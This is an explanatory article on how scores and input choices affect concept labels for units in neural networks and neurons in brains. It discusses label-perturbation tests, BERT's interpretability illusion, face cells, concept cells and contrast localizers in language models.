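Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests. Both start from the labels for a unit's correct concept. The *missing-labels test* changes each 1 to a 0 with probability one half, which simulates a description that is too narrow. The *extra-labels test* changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until the number of 1s roughly doubles, which simulates a description that is too broad. The score should fall in both cases. The researchers put every score on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score passed a test if it fell by more than 0.001 for more than 90 percent of units.

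The tests used real units from eight combinations of network, layer and dataset, covering images and text. They also used simulated ideal neurons, which match their concept exactly, for concepts present in anywhere from half of all inputs to one in 10,000. The table gives the averages for real units.

| Score | Falls when labels are removed | Falls when labels are added | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
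| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fails |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |

Recall scores 0 percent because extra labels can't reduce the number of activating inputs labelled with the concept, so recall can't fall. Precision's 45.7 percent is close to the 50 percent expected by chance, because removing labels at random is as likely to raise as to lower the share of the remaining labelled inputs that activate the unit.

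Three other scores pass. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, and always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU. Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the means. The area under the precision-recall curve combines recall and precision over all thresholds.

The 90 percent mark applies to averages, which hide some weak results. On the output neurons of one scene classifier, IoU fell for only 57 percent of neurons when labels were removed. Nobody knows the correct concepts for the hidden neurons, so the researchers used whichever concept had the highest IoU, which probably gives IoU an advantage. The ideal neurons have neither problem, and they give the same result for every score in the table.

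The researchers also repeated the tests with real narrower and broader categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to address the possible objection that nobody would propose a random half of all pets as a concept. Mean activation difference fell for 52 percent of units with real narrower categories and 58 percent with random ones. Recall still never fell with broader categories.

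### Why rare concepts cause the failures

Suppose 10,000 inputs include 200 animals, of which 100 are pets, and 50 of the pets are dogs. A perfect pet neuron is 1 on every pet and 0 on everything else. For "pet", the mean activation difference is 1 − 0 = 1. For "dog", the average activation on the dogs is also 1. The other 9,950 inputs include 50 pets that aren't dogs, so their average activation is 50/9,950, or about 0.005, and the difference is about 0.995.

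| Description | Mean activation difference | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 0.995 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

The label "dog" misses half of what the neuron responds to, but its score drops by only 0.005, because the 50 inputs that count against it are averaged with 9,900 that contain no pet. If pets were ten times rarer, the drop would be 0.0005, which is too small to register in the test. IoU stays at 0.5 and correlation at about 0.71 however rare pets are. If the test compared only a set of dogs with a set of cars, "dog" and "pet" would tie, because neither set contains cats.

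The results on real units fit this explanation. In a dataset of bird photographs where every concept occurs in at least 5 percent of the images, mean activation difference passes both tests. In one network, it falls for 95 percent of neurons in one test and 99 percent in the other. On ImageNet, where each class makes up 0.1 percent of the images, it falls for only about half of the neurons when labels are removed. The problem is likely to be worse for the latents of sparse autoencoders, which are zero on most inputs.

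Rare concepts also make some scores noisy. According to Yan and colleagues, the error in recall or precision depends on the number of inputs in that score's denominator. Suppose a neuron is on for 500 of 10,000 inputs and the concept occurs in 10. Recall is then calculated over 500 inputs, and by their formula it is within 0.06 of its true value with 95 percent confidence. Precision is calculated over 10 inputs, and the margin is 0.43. Accuracy uses all 10,000 inputs and has the smallest error, but it fails both label tests.

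### Ranking the right concept among wrong ones

The label tests compare a correct description with a damaged copy of itself. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether a score ranks the correct description above real alternatives. They took units with known concepts, mostly output neurons, and scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate concept. They then ranked all the pairings together and measured how consistently the correct ones were at the top. This measure is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to 0 for a random one.

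Averaged over ten settings, correlation did best with 0.877. IoU got 0.814, precision 0.804, mean activation difference 0.695 and recall 0.672.

A method's score depends on how hard the alternative concepts are to rule out. For the 1,000 output neurons of one ImageNet classifier, with the 1,000 class names as candidates, mean activation difference scored 0.9994, about as good as correlation. The researchers then added 400 broader categories, both as candidates and as neurons. Mean activation difference dropped to 0.187 and recall to 0.083, while correlation only dropped to 0.940. Testing mean activation difference only against unrelated alternatives, such as "teapot" for a beagle neuron, would have missed this weakness.

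This test may be a little unfair to mean activation difference. The score favours neurons with large activations, so a wrong pairing for one of them can outrank a correct pairing for another neuron, even if the correct concept scores highest for each neuron separately. Output neurons may also be unlike hidden ones, because they are trained to match the labels. The researchers advise against relying too heavily on these results for hidden neurons.

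### Choosing which inputs to score

A good formula can still give bad results if the inputs are a biased sample. Labelling every input is expensive, so some studies use "top-and-random" sampling, in which half the inputs are top-activating and half are random. These include studies that use simulation scoring, which compares real activations with those a language model predicts from the description. In the extra-labels test, Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation fell for 99.9 percent of units when calculated on the full dataset, but for only 60 percent when calculated on 25 top-activating and 25 random inputs.

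The pet neuron's 25 top-activating inputs are all pets, so "pet" and "animal" both fit them. To distinguish the two descriptions, the sample must include an animal that isn't a pet, and only 1 percent of the 10,000 inputs are such animals. The chance that 25 random inputs include none is 0.99²⁵, or about 78 percent. In that case, both descriptions give the same labels on the sample and get the same score, so the score is close to a measure of recall.

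Oversampling some inputs is harmless if you give them proportionally less weight. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, choose informative inputs more often, and an input with 50 times the usual chance of selection counts for a fiftieth as much. They estimate that labelling the whole dataset for one neuron and one description would cost about $600 with three raters per image. Their method uses 90 images and two raters, and costs $0.72.

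Rater errors also matter more for rare concepts. The raters were wrong about 13 percent of the time, so if 10 images out of 10,000 contained the concept, a single rater would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 1,300 others. The researchers therefore combine the ratings with a prior estimate of how likely each image is to contain the concept.

They used this method to compare five ways of describing hidden neurons, on 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers. The best descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.15 to 0.24 with the activations, depending on the network and the prior. A correlation of 0.24 means the description accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in a neuron's activation. Rating errors probably lower these figures somewhat, and the study limited the best method to one concept per neuron. Still, a typical single-concept name seems to leave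 most of a hidden neuron's behaviour unexplained.

Generated images introduce the opposite bias. A researcher testing "dog" might have an image generator make 50 pictures of dogs and compare them with ordinary photographs from a dataset, all labelled "not dog". Some of those photographs show dogs, so the labels are incomplete in the same way as in the missing-labels test. Studies that do this mostly use scores that missing labels barely affect, such as mean activation difference. That is reasonable given the faulty labels, but those scores can't detect a description that is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest having a model label all the images, or measuring precision on generated images and recall on existing ones, then combining the two into an F1-score.

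### The dispute over object detectors

The choice of score also explains much of a disagreement about whether image networks contain neurons that detect objects. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) reported that a network trained only to classify scenes had learned to detect objects. They showed people the 60 images that activated a neuron most, and counted the neuron as a detector if more than 75 percent of those images showed the same object, such as a lamp. They call this percentage precision, but it is recall as defined here, so a neuron can qualify as a lamp detector even if it does not respond to most lamps.

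*Network Dissection* (2017) measures the pixel-by-pixel intersection over union (IoU) between the region where a neuron is active and the region labelled with a concept. It calls the neuron a detector if the IoU exceeds 0.04. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that this threshold is surprisingly low and unexplained, and that even the best example neurons reach only about 0.30. If the two regions are the same size, an IoU of 0.04 means that their overlap covers less than 8 percent of each. IoU passes the label tests, but these check whether the score falls when the description gets worse, not how high it must be for a neuron to count as a detector.

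The low threshold has some justification. *Network Dissection* found that changing it changes the number of detectors but not how the networks rank against each other, so the choice matters less for comparing networks. A neuron that responds only to dogs' heads may also respond to every dog and still have a low pixel overlap with "dog". If the head takes up a fifth of the dog, the IoU can't exceed 0.2.

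Gale and colleagues, whose study of AlexNet includes the supposed Monarch butterfly detector, compared several scores on the same neurons. One was the class selectivity index, on which the Monarch unit scored 0.92. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) had adapted this index from neuroscience in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, where they noted that it isn't a perfect measure of the information in a unit.

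The scores often disagreed. The hidden neuron with the highest selectivity index scored 0.94 for its best class, but only 11 of its 100 top-activating images belonged to that class. Another neuron had almost equal scores for maypoles (0.813) and chainsaws (0.808), but the most common class among its top-activating images was orangutans. Monarchs made up 97 percent of a third neuron's top-activating images, but only 8 percent of all Monarchs activated it more than every non-Monarch image did. That 8 percent was the highest such figure for any hidden neuron examined in AlexNet.

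Gale and colleagues then examined two other networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, in which *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extension of the earlier study, had identified about 50 neurons as bus detectors. They tested these neurons on 100,000 images, 300 of which showed buses. No neuron had more than 58 buses among its 100 top-activating images, and several had none.

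These neurons are poor bus detectors, but some carry a good deal of information about buses. In one VGG-16 neuron, the average activation was 158 on bus images and 15 on other images, and 53 of the 100 images that activated it most were of buses, about 180 times their share of the dataset. But almost half of the non-bus images also activated it to some degree. Some of these activations may not be errors, because ImageNet gives each photograph a single class. A street scene labelled "traffic light" counts as a non-bus image even if there is a bus in it.

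Gale and colleagues accept that how selective an "object detector" must be is partly a question of terminology. On the strictest definition, every image of the object activates the neuron more than any other image does. They also consider a looser definition, which requires that at some threshold the neuron is on for most images of the object, and most of the images that turn it on show the object. Recall and precision must therefore both exceed one half at the same threshold, which implies an IoU above one third when counting whole images. They conclude that the hidden layers of these networks contain no object detectors. This contradicts the name Zhou and colleagues gave to the neurons, though not what they saw in the top 60 images.

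### Concepts and inputs outside the test

Passing the label tests is a minimum requirement for a score. Cosine similarity passes both, but when Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in a bird classifier, its result on the known-concept test fell from 0.90 to 0.04. The other scores didn't change. Adding a constant doesn't change which inputs a neuron responds to most, and the next layer can easily compensate for it, so cosine similarity's sensitivity to it is a serious flaw, which neither label test reveals.

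Even a score without such flaws can only rank the concepts on its list. *Network Dissection* acknowledges that a neuron will score poorly if its concept is missing from the labelled dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that methods using that dataset did badly on later layers of ImageNet classifiers because the dataset lacks many animal species. In the example with 10,000 inputs, "dog" and "animal" both have an IoU of 0.5 for the pet neuron. If the list contains only those two concepts, the low value is a warning that neither is right. Recall and precision also show that "dog" is too narrow and "animal" too broad, but a person still has to come up with "pet" and add it to the list.

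Even a perfect score would not establish which concept the neuron detects, because any other concept with the same labels in that dataset would also score perfectly. The label tests never include such a case. They create the wrong description by changing labels, so it always differs from the right one on some inputs.

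## How a neuron's apparent concept changes with the inputs shown

Two concepts with the same labels in one dataset often have different labels in another, so researchers can check a neuron's name by recording its activations on several datasets. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues did this with Google's language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Many neurons seemed to respond to a clear theme within any one collection of text, but the theme often changed between collections.

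### One neuron, three themes

BERT turns a sentence into lists of numbers that other software can use, for instance to sort questions by topic. It places a marker at the start of each sentence, and Bolukbasi and colleagues represented the whole sentence by the last layer's activations at that marker. The layer has 768 neurons, so each sentence gives 768 activations. They recorded these activations for 624,712 sentences: 164,246 questions from the website Quora, 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, 203,736 from a random part of Wikipedia, and 198,085 from online novels.

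On the Quora questions, the top-activating inputs for neuron 221 included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Those inputs alone would suggest that the neuron detects song titles. On the question-answering passages, the top inputs included sentences that open with a full date and describe plans for a football stadium, an air battle in 1940 and a newsletter from the manager of the band Queen. On the novels, they included sentences in which somebody takes a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat.

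The problem would not have shown up with more Quora questions, with some of them held out to test the name, or with the resampling test that Yan and colleagues use.

### Random directions look just as meaningful

To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues read many sets of ten sentences and noted any property the sentences shared, such as subject, wording or length. Each set contained either the top-activating inputs of a randomly chosen neuron, the top-activating inputs of a random direction (with arbitrary weights on all 768 neurons), or random sentences. Two annotators read each set. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or random.

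| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The low figure for random sentences suggests that most of the patterns reflect something the top-activating inputs have in common. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, and the patterns were about equally strong, covering an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions. So a clear theme in a neuron's top-activating inputs is not evidence that the neuron is more meaningful than an arbitrary mixture of neurons.

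The researchers grouped descriptions that meant the same thing and counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. A neuron with one stable theme would have a count of 1. Some of the excess may come from annotators who listed more than one pattern for a set, but the themes, which ranged from military conflict to flirtation, were often unrelated.

These samples are small, with only five to eight sets of neuron sentences per collection. Both annotators found a pattern in all 14 sets from the two Wikipedia collections, but in only three of the six sets from the novels.

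### Why the themes change

One of the three causes Bolukbasi and colleagues give is that each collection covers only a narrow range of English. A simple classifier they trained on BERT's activations identified a sentence's collection with high accuracy. The collections therefore occupy largely separate regions of activation space, so the sentences furthest along a direction in one region may not resemble those furthest along it in another.

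The top ten sentences from two collections may activate a neuron to different degrees. When the researchers compared pairs of collections, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38 percent of cases. In the rest, every top-ten sentence in one collection had a higher activation than any in the other. Some of the changes in theme may therefore reflect the difference between a neuron's strong and moderate activations, which is one reason to use explanations that cover the whole activation range.

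This explains why the themes differ, but not why there are themes at all. The second cause is that BERT gives similar activations to sentences with similar meanings, so the sentences form clusters. As a rough analogy, if similar shops tend to be close together, the ten northernmost shops may all be bakeries in one city and garages in another, even though a shop's type doesn't depend on how far north it is.

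Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether the themes come from clusters by comparing the similarities among the top-activating sentences with the similarities between each of those sentences and its ten nearest neighbours in the full activation space. If a theme comes from a cluster, the two sets should overlap. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average overlap was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004). The researchers conclude that the patterns come primarily from clusters, but both figures are so low that it is hard to say how much of each theme the clusters explain.

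Unusual sentences partly explain why a neuron's apparent concept changes with the inputs shown. A Quora question about a line by Snoop Dogg was among the ten most activating sentences for 56 of the 768 neurons. The most unusual 1 percent of Quora questions filled 48 percent of the places in all the neurons' top-ten lists. A sentence far from all the others will be extreme in many directions at once, so the song questions at the top for neuron 221 may reflect the Quora dataset more than what the neuron detects. Unusual sentences aren't the whole explanation, because the themes kept changing when the researchers left out the most unusual 1 percent or even 10 percent of sentences.

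The third cause is that some annotators evidently see patterns more readily than others. One of the six found an average of 1.6 patterns per set, while another found 0.56.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A *global concept* has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point in activation space, moving along it leads to more and more sentences about mathematics.
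- A *dataset-level concept* has a direction that works only in the region where the sentences of one collection lie.
- A *local concept* has no direction. Sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but they don't become steadily more common along any line.

If "mathematics" is a global concept and a neuron lies along its direction, we have some support for saying that the neuron detects mathematics in general. If it is a dataset-level concept, we have support only for saying that the neuron detects mathematics in the dataset studied. If it is local, even that claim is doubtful, because the neuron's top ten sentences may all be mathematical while its activation on the other sentences is unrelated to mathematics.

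The researchers looked for global concepts by using individual words as stand-ins. For each neuron, they sorted a collection's sentences by activation, split them into five equal groups and counted how often a word occurred in each group. They repeated this for 915 words that were common in all four collections. If the five counts were in random order, they would rise or fall steadily through the groups in 2 of the 120 possible orders, or 1.7 percent of the time.

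In each collection, 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, but only 1.9 percent did so in all four collections. More than 90 percent of the trends found in any one collection were therefore absent from at least one of the others.

But 1.9 percent is far more than chance would produce. If all the orders were random and independent, we would expect fewer than one of the roughly 700,000 pairings to pass in all four collections, and about 13,000 did. BERT seems to have some directions that track the same thing in very different kinds of text. The words with the most trends were mostly function words, such as "can", "is" and "was", but the quotation mark had the most, with steady trends along 125 neurons. This doesn't make any of the 125 a quotation-mark detector, because with so many sentences, a slight trend in a common word is enough to pass.

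Global concepts like these are hard to find by reading top-activating inputs. A sentence usually involves several concepts, and the top ten sentences may share one that the neuron doesn't detect. If a direction combines ten global concepts, each of its top ten sentences might illustrate a different one, and a reader would see no pattern.

### Testing the name on new images

BERT is an old model and small by current standards. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied its last layer in detail and looked only informally at two earlier ones, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to newer language models. The causes they describe are more general, because any model that puts similar inputs close together could produce the same illusion when researchers probe it with a narrow dataset.

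Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, found that some names given to units in image networks hold up on new inputs and others don't. They examined eight networks trained on unlabelled photographs and picked out units that responded more to faces than to either objects or scenes. Neuroscientists call this kind of comparison a localizer, and researchers now use localizers on language models too. Janini and Cichy then tested the units on two other image sets, one in colour on white backgrounds and the other in black and white on scrambled backgrounds.

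On the new images, the face units in the final stage of all eight networks still responded more to faces, on average, than to any other category. Units chosen in the same way from earlier stages or from an untrained network lost their selectivity. Since the original comparison had found candidate face units even in the untrained network, passing it once is weak evidence that a unit detects faces.

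The face units consistently preferred faces across image sets. Even in the final stage, though, they also responded more to curved textures and rounded objects than to angular ones.

### What face cells respond to besides faces

Neuroscientists have a long-running dispute about face cells in macaque monkeys. These neurons are in the inferotemporal cortex, a region that helps recognise objects, and many of them lie in clusters called face patches. Researchers often summarise the two-set comparison that identifies them as

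d′ = (mean response to faces − mean response to objects) / √(average of the two variances).

The threshold for calling a neuron a face cell varies between studies. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* uses a d′ of 1, while *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (Shi, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.2. If responses to faces and to objects follow bell curves with the same spread, a random face produces a stronger response than a random object 76 percent of the time at a d′ of 1 and 56 percent of the time at a d′ of 0.2.

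There are two main interpretations of what these cells do. The *domain-specific* interpretation is that they have special machinery for faces, which first detects a face and then analyses its details. This fits the finding that electrically stimulating face patches distorts the appearance of faces but not of other objects. The *domain-general* interpretation is that each cell measures some combination of visual features that any object can have, and faces happen to have a lot of that combination.

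Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) argue in *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific* that face cells are tuned to domain-general visual features rather than to faces specifically. They recorded responses to hundreds of objects and found that a neuron's responses to objects other than faces predicted how strongly it favoured faces. Colour and simple shape properties did not explain this relationship.

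Illusory faces provide further evidence. People readily see a face in an object if parts of it look like two eyes above a mouth. The illusion depends on that arrangement. *Face cells encode object parts* reports that when pictures of such objects were cut into quarters and shuffled, people's ratings of how easily they could see a face fell from 7.2 to 1.8 out of 10.

The cells depended on the arrangement much less than people did. Shuffling reduced the d′ between illusory faces and matched objects to 37 percent of its original value in one part of the inferotemporal cortex and 57 percent in another, compared with 15 percent in people who said they had never mentally reassembled the pieces. The researchers also showed each quarter separately. Responses to the quarters containing the "eyes" were enough to produce 75 to 78 percent of the cells' original selectivity, compared with about 16 percent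 for people's ratings, even though an "eye" on its own is just an object part.

The researchers then built a model of each neuron from its responses to ordinary objects alone. The models' predictions of how strongly different neurons would favour illusory faces correlated with the measured values at 0.71 and 0.76 in the two regions. This suggests that the cells respond to features that many objects share, as the domain-general reading predicts. But the test used illusory faces rather than real ones, and other experiments have found that scrambling a real face into many small pieces greatly weakens the response.

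### A code that switches after a tenth of a second

Shi and colleagues tested the two readings. They showed macaques 1,525 photographs of human faces and 1,392 pictures of other objects, each for 150 milliseconds, while recording from two face patches. They described each picture with 60 numbers, which they got by running the picture through AlexNet and reducing the activations of one layer.

They then calculated each cell's *preferred axis*, which is the set of 60 weights that best predicts the cell's response as a weighted sum of those numbers. They calculated one axis from responses to objects and another from responses to faces. If the domain-general reading is right, the two axes should point the same way, because the cell measures the same features in every picture.

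The neurons' preferred axes, the directions in feature space along which their responses increased, differed between objects and faces. Axes measured with objects mostly pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie, so the neurons responded more strongly to objects whose general features were more face-like. Axes measured with faces pointed in many directions. Tuning measured on either category explained none of the variation in responses to the other.

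An invented example shows how this can happen in a cell that passes the two-set comparison. Suppose every picture has a roundness score x, which runs from 0 to 0.5 for objects and from 0.6 to 1 for faces. The cell responds to an object with 2 + 4x and to a face with 12 − 4x. Its responses range from 2 to 4 for objects and from 8 to 9.6 for faces.

| Pictures shown | What the cell appears to do |
|---|---|
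| Faces and objects, compared by average | Respond to faces |
| Objects only | Respond more to rounder things |
| Faces only | Respond less to rounder things |

Each description is correct for the pictures it was based on. But a researcher who had tested only objects would expect the roundest face to produce the strongest response of all the faces, and it produces the weakest.

Shi and colleagues tested whether any model fitted to objects might fail on faces simply because faces are so different. They used face-selective units from AlexNet itself, which have a single axis by construction. The units' face and object axes were correlated, so the difference between the two sets of pictures doesn't by itself explain the result in the monkeys.

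When the researchers recalculated the axes in 20-millisecond windows, the face and object axes roughly agreed between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared. At about 100 milliseconds, the face axes changed while the object axes stayed the same. In the patch called ML, 62 percent of cells reversed their tuning along the two main dimensions of the object space. In the other patch, AM, 57 percent did so, slightly later. An average over the whole response mixes the two periods, which is probably why the face axes had seemed to point in so many directions.

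The cells also became sensitive to finer details of faces. One cell began to distinguish faces with closely spaced eyes and a sharp chin from those with widely spaced eyes and a round chin. The later responses of many cells together gave better reconstructions of the face a monkey was looking at than the early responses did. A decoder trained on the early responses failed completely on the later ones, and vice versa.

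A strong response isn't enough to cause the switch. The 100 most effective objects produced responses 1.29 times as strong, on average, as the 100 least effective faces, but only the faces caused the switch. Pictures of animal bodies without heads, for example, were effective but didn't cause it. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* suggests that bodies may activate face cells because the cells are sensitive to learned relationships between objects, and faces usually appear with bodies. Monkey faces caused a clear switch, dog faces a variable one, and illusory faces a weaker one.

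Shi and colleagues conclude that face cells start with a code that applies to all objects and then switch to one specific to faces. The original label was therefore partly right, but the two-set comparison that produced it would have had the same result if the code had stayed general throughout. The label also omits a change in the cells' function. On this account, they work as face detectors in the early period, while their code is general, and mainly tell one face from another once the code becomes specific to faces.

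If this is correct, the evidence for both readings may be sound. Shi and colleagues point out that Vinken and colleagues compared responses to faces and objects but didn't examine how tuning changed over time. The neuroscientist Shahab Bakhtiari, who wasn't involved in the research, similarly said in The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) that the two theories were based on looking at the same thing at different times.

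Johannes Fahrenfort told The Transmitter that the switch could also be a change in perceptual organisation or conscious experience. Yuelin Shi replied that these could be descriptions of the same event at different levels, but that the results point strongly to a move from detecting faces to distinguishing them. The main analysis covers 151 cells from one monkey, with similar results in two others. All three monkeys viewed the pictures passively, so the experiment doesn't show that they used the later code to recognise anyone.

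### The "Jennifer Aniston" cell and the pictures nobody showed

Researchers can show monkeys thousands of pictures over many sessions, but human patients usually have much less time, so researchers have to guess in advance which pictures will matter. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, an area important for memory, to find the source of their seizures. The electrodes picked up 993 neurons or small groups of neurons.

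In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview with the patient. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight versions of each picture that had produced a response. One cell responded to all seven pictures of Jennifer Aniston on her own, with an average of 4.85 spikes (electrical pulses) compared with 0.02 before the pictures appeared. It responded very weakly or not at all to the other 80 pictures, which included some of Aniston with Brad Pitt.

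This is better evidence than comparing dogs with cars, because the pictures of a person varied so much. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of the actor Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name, but not to other images of Catwoman. A photograph and a written name share almost no visual features, so a visual confound is unlikely.

In a third patient, a group of neurons responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had identified both as the Opera House, so the researchers counted them as one landmark. Someone who knew only which buildings were pictured would have concluded that the neurons responded to two different things.

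Quian Quiroga and colleagues acknowledge that they could explore only a tiny part of the possible stimuli, so the cells might also respond to pictures the patients never saw. They add that finding an effective picture so quickly suggests that each cell may respond to more than one kind of thing. If a cell responded to only one person in the world, a set of 94 pictures would be unlikely to include that person.

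Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this argument into an estimate. Let a be the share of all the things a person can recognise that activate a given cell. If every value of a is equally likely beforehand and the cell responds to r out of S pictures, the probability of each value afterwards is proportional to

aʳ(1 − a)ˢ⁻ʳ.

For a cell that responds to one picture out of 100, the most likely value of a is 1 percent. But many recorded cells respond to nothing, and leaving them out would make the estimate too high. To include them, Waydo and colleagues extended the formula to whole recording sessions and applied it to 1,425 neurons or small groups of neurons from 34 sessions. Their average estimate of a was 0.54 percent. If an adult can recognise 10,000 to 30,000 distinct people, places and objects, each cell responds to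 roughly 50 to 150 of them, which is the estimate that Gale and colleagues cite. Each of those people, places and objects could appear in any number of pictures.

Suppose each of the 80 other pictures showed something different and the Aniston cell had this estimated 0.54 percent chance of responding to each. The chance of it responding to none of them would be 0.9946⁸⁰, or about 65 percent. A cell that responds to a hundred different things would therefore appear to respond only to Jennifer Aniston in most such experiments. To have a 95 percent chance of finding one more thing that activates it, the researchers would have needed to show about 550 pictures. At the study's pace of about 89 pictures in half an hour, that would take around three hours, and the recording conditions can change within a few hours.

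The estimate is uncertain, and the average rises to 1.2 percent with a looser definition of a response. Waydo and colleagues think the true value may be lower than their estimates, because electrodes miss neurons that stay silent and because the patients mostly saw familiar things, which may produce more responses. They also mention that the cells might signal that something is familiar or recent rather than identify it. In that case, each cell might respond to only one or a few of perhaps hundreds of things the memory system is tracking at the time.

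The Aniston cell also responded to a picture of Lisa Kudrow, who acted with Aniston in the television series *Friends*, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (2021). This is direct evidence that the name was too narrow. A broader name such as "the cast of *Friends*" might not fit either. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) argue that such cells link things a person has come to associate and don't follow tidy categories. They describe a cell that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three acted in *Rocky* films.

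Researchers even dispute whether these cells respond to particular people or to kinds of faces. Cao (2025) contrasts an exemplar-based model, in which a cell responds selectively to many images of one person, with a feature-based model, in which responses vary gradually with facial features. Arruda and Quian Quiroga doubt recent evidence for "feature neurons" in this area, partly because the study reporting it showed each picture only once and used a low threshold for counting a response. They also argue that the responses came too late to reflect visual processing, and that a cell that seems to respond to similar faces may instead respond to people whom the patient associates with each other. Distinguishing these explanations would require pictures of unconnected people who look alike and of connected people who look different.

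The choice of pictures can also affect whether a cell's response seems all-or-nothing. *Single-neuron mechanisms of neural adaptation in the human temporal lobe* (2023) used pictures from narrow categories, such as insects and clothes, and found cells that responded to several members of a category with different strengths. Earlier studies had used very mixed sets of pictures to get responses from as many cells as possible. A cell that responds strongly to wasps and weakly to beetles will look like an all-or-nothing wasp cell if the wasp is the only insect in the set.

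A neuron's selectivity can go undetected if the pictures shown don't include the concept it responds to. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026) reports 314 neurons that each responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of these neurons also responded to the matching written name. It notes that any of the neurons that didn't respond might have done so if the researchers had shown the right concept.

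## Intervening on units picked by comparing two input sets

Recorded activations can't establish that a network uses a unit for a task, however many datasets they come from. To test for such use, researchers often pick units by comparing activations on two input sets, ablate them (set their activations to zero), and check whether the network gets worse at that task.

### A localizer for language

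The method comes from brain imaging, where neuroscientists find the areas that process language by comparing brain responses to sentences with responses to lists of made-up words. This comparison is called a *contrast localizer*.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied it to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words, and recorded every unit at the output of each transformer block (one of the repeated stages that make up the model). They then calculated a t-statistic for each unit:

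t = (mean on target texts − mean on control texts) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the activations on the two sets, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of texts. The numerator is the difference in mean activation, though some studies use the absolute value of each activation. The denominator measures the uncertainty in that difference, so t is high for units that respond differently to the two sets and consistently within each. The top 1 percent of units by t-value became the model's "language network". A model with 32 blocks of 4,096 units has 131,072 units, so about 1,310 are selected, however low their t-values are.

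Zeroing the language units did much more damage than zeroing random units. AlKhamissi and colleagues give examples from five models that normally complete "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Four still did so with 1 percent of their units zeroed at random, but when the language units were zeroed instead, one model produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Across ten models, zeroing 0.125 percent of units lowered scores on language tests by 0.8 standard deviations when they were language units and by 0.1 when they were random.

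The selected units also responded most to sentences, less to scrambled real words and to grammatical sentences built from made-up words, and least to scrambled made-up words. This pattern supports the units' name better than the original comparison does, because a detector of familiar words would not respond more to made-up words in grammatical sentences than to scrambled ones. But these responses are averages over many units, some of which may track familiar words while others track word order.

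Showing that the units serve language in particular is harder. People with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason. But a language model receives every task as text, and AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't do any task set in words without its language units. Removing units that the model needs for everything would therefore cause the same damage.

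### Theory of mind and arithmetic

The results were less consistent for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units that serve theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, and units that serve demanding reasoning. They found evidence of specialisation for theory of mind in four of ten models and for demanding reasoning in three of ten.

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested both localizers on 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also accept images. The models had 3 to 90 billion parameters.

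| | Theory of mind | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Target texts | 10 stories in which a character has a false belief | 100 sums with numbers from 100 to 200 |
| Control texts | 10 stories in which a photograph is out of date | 100 sums with numbers from 1 to 20 |
| Tests after ablation | ToMi, OpenToM, FanToM | MATH, MathVista, MMStar |

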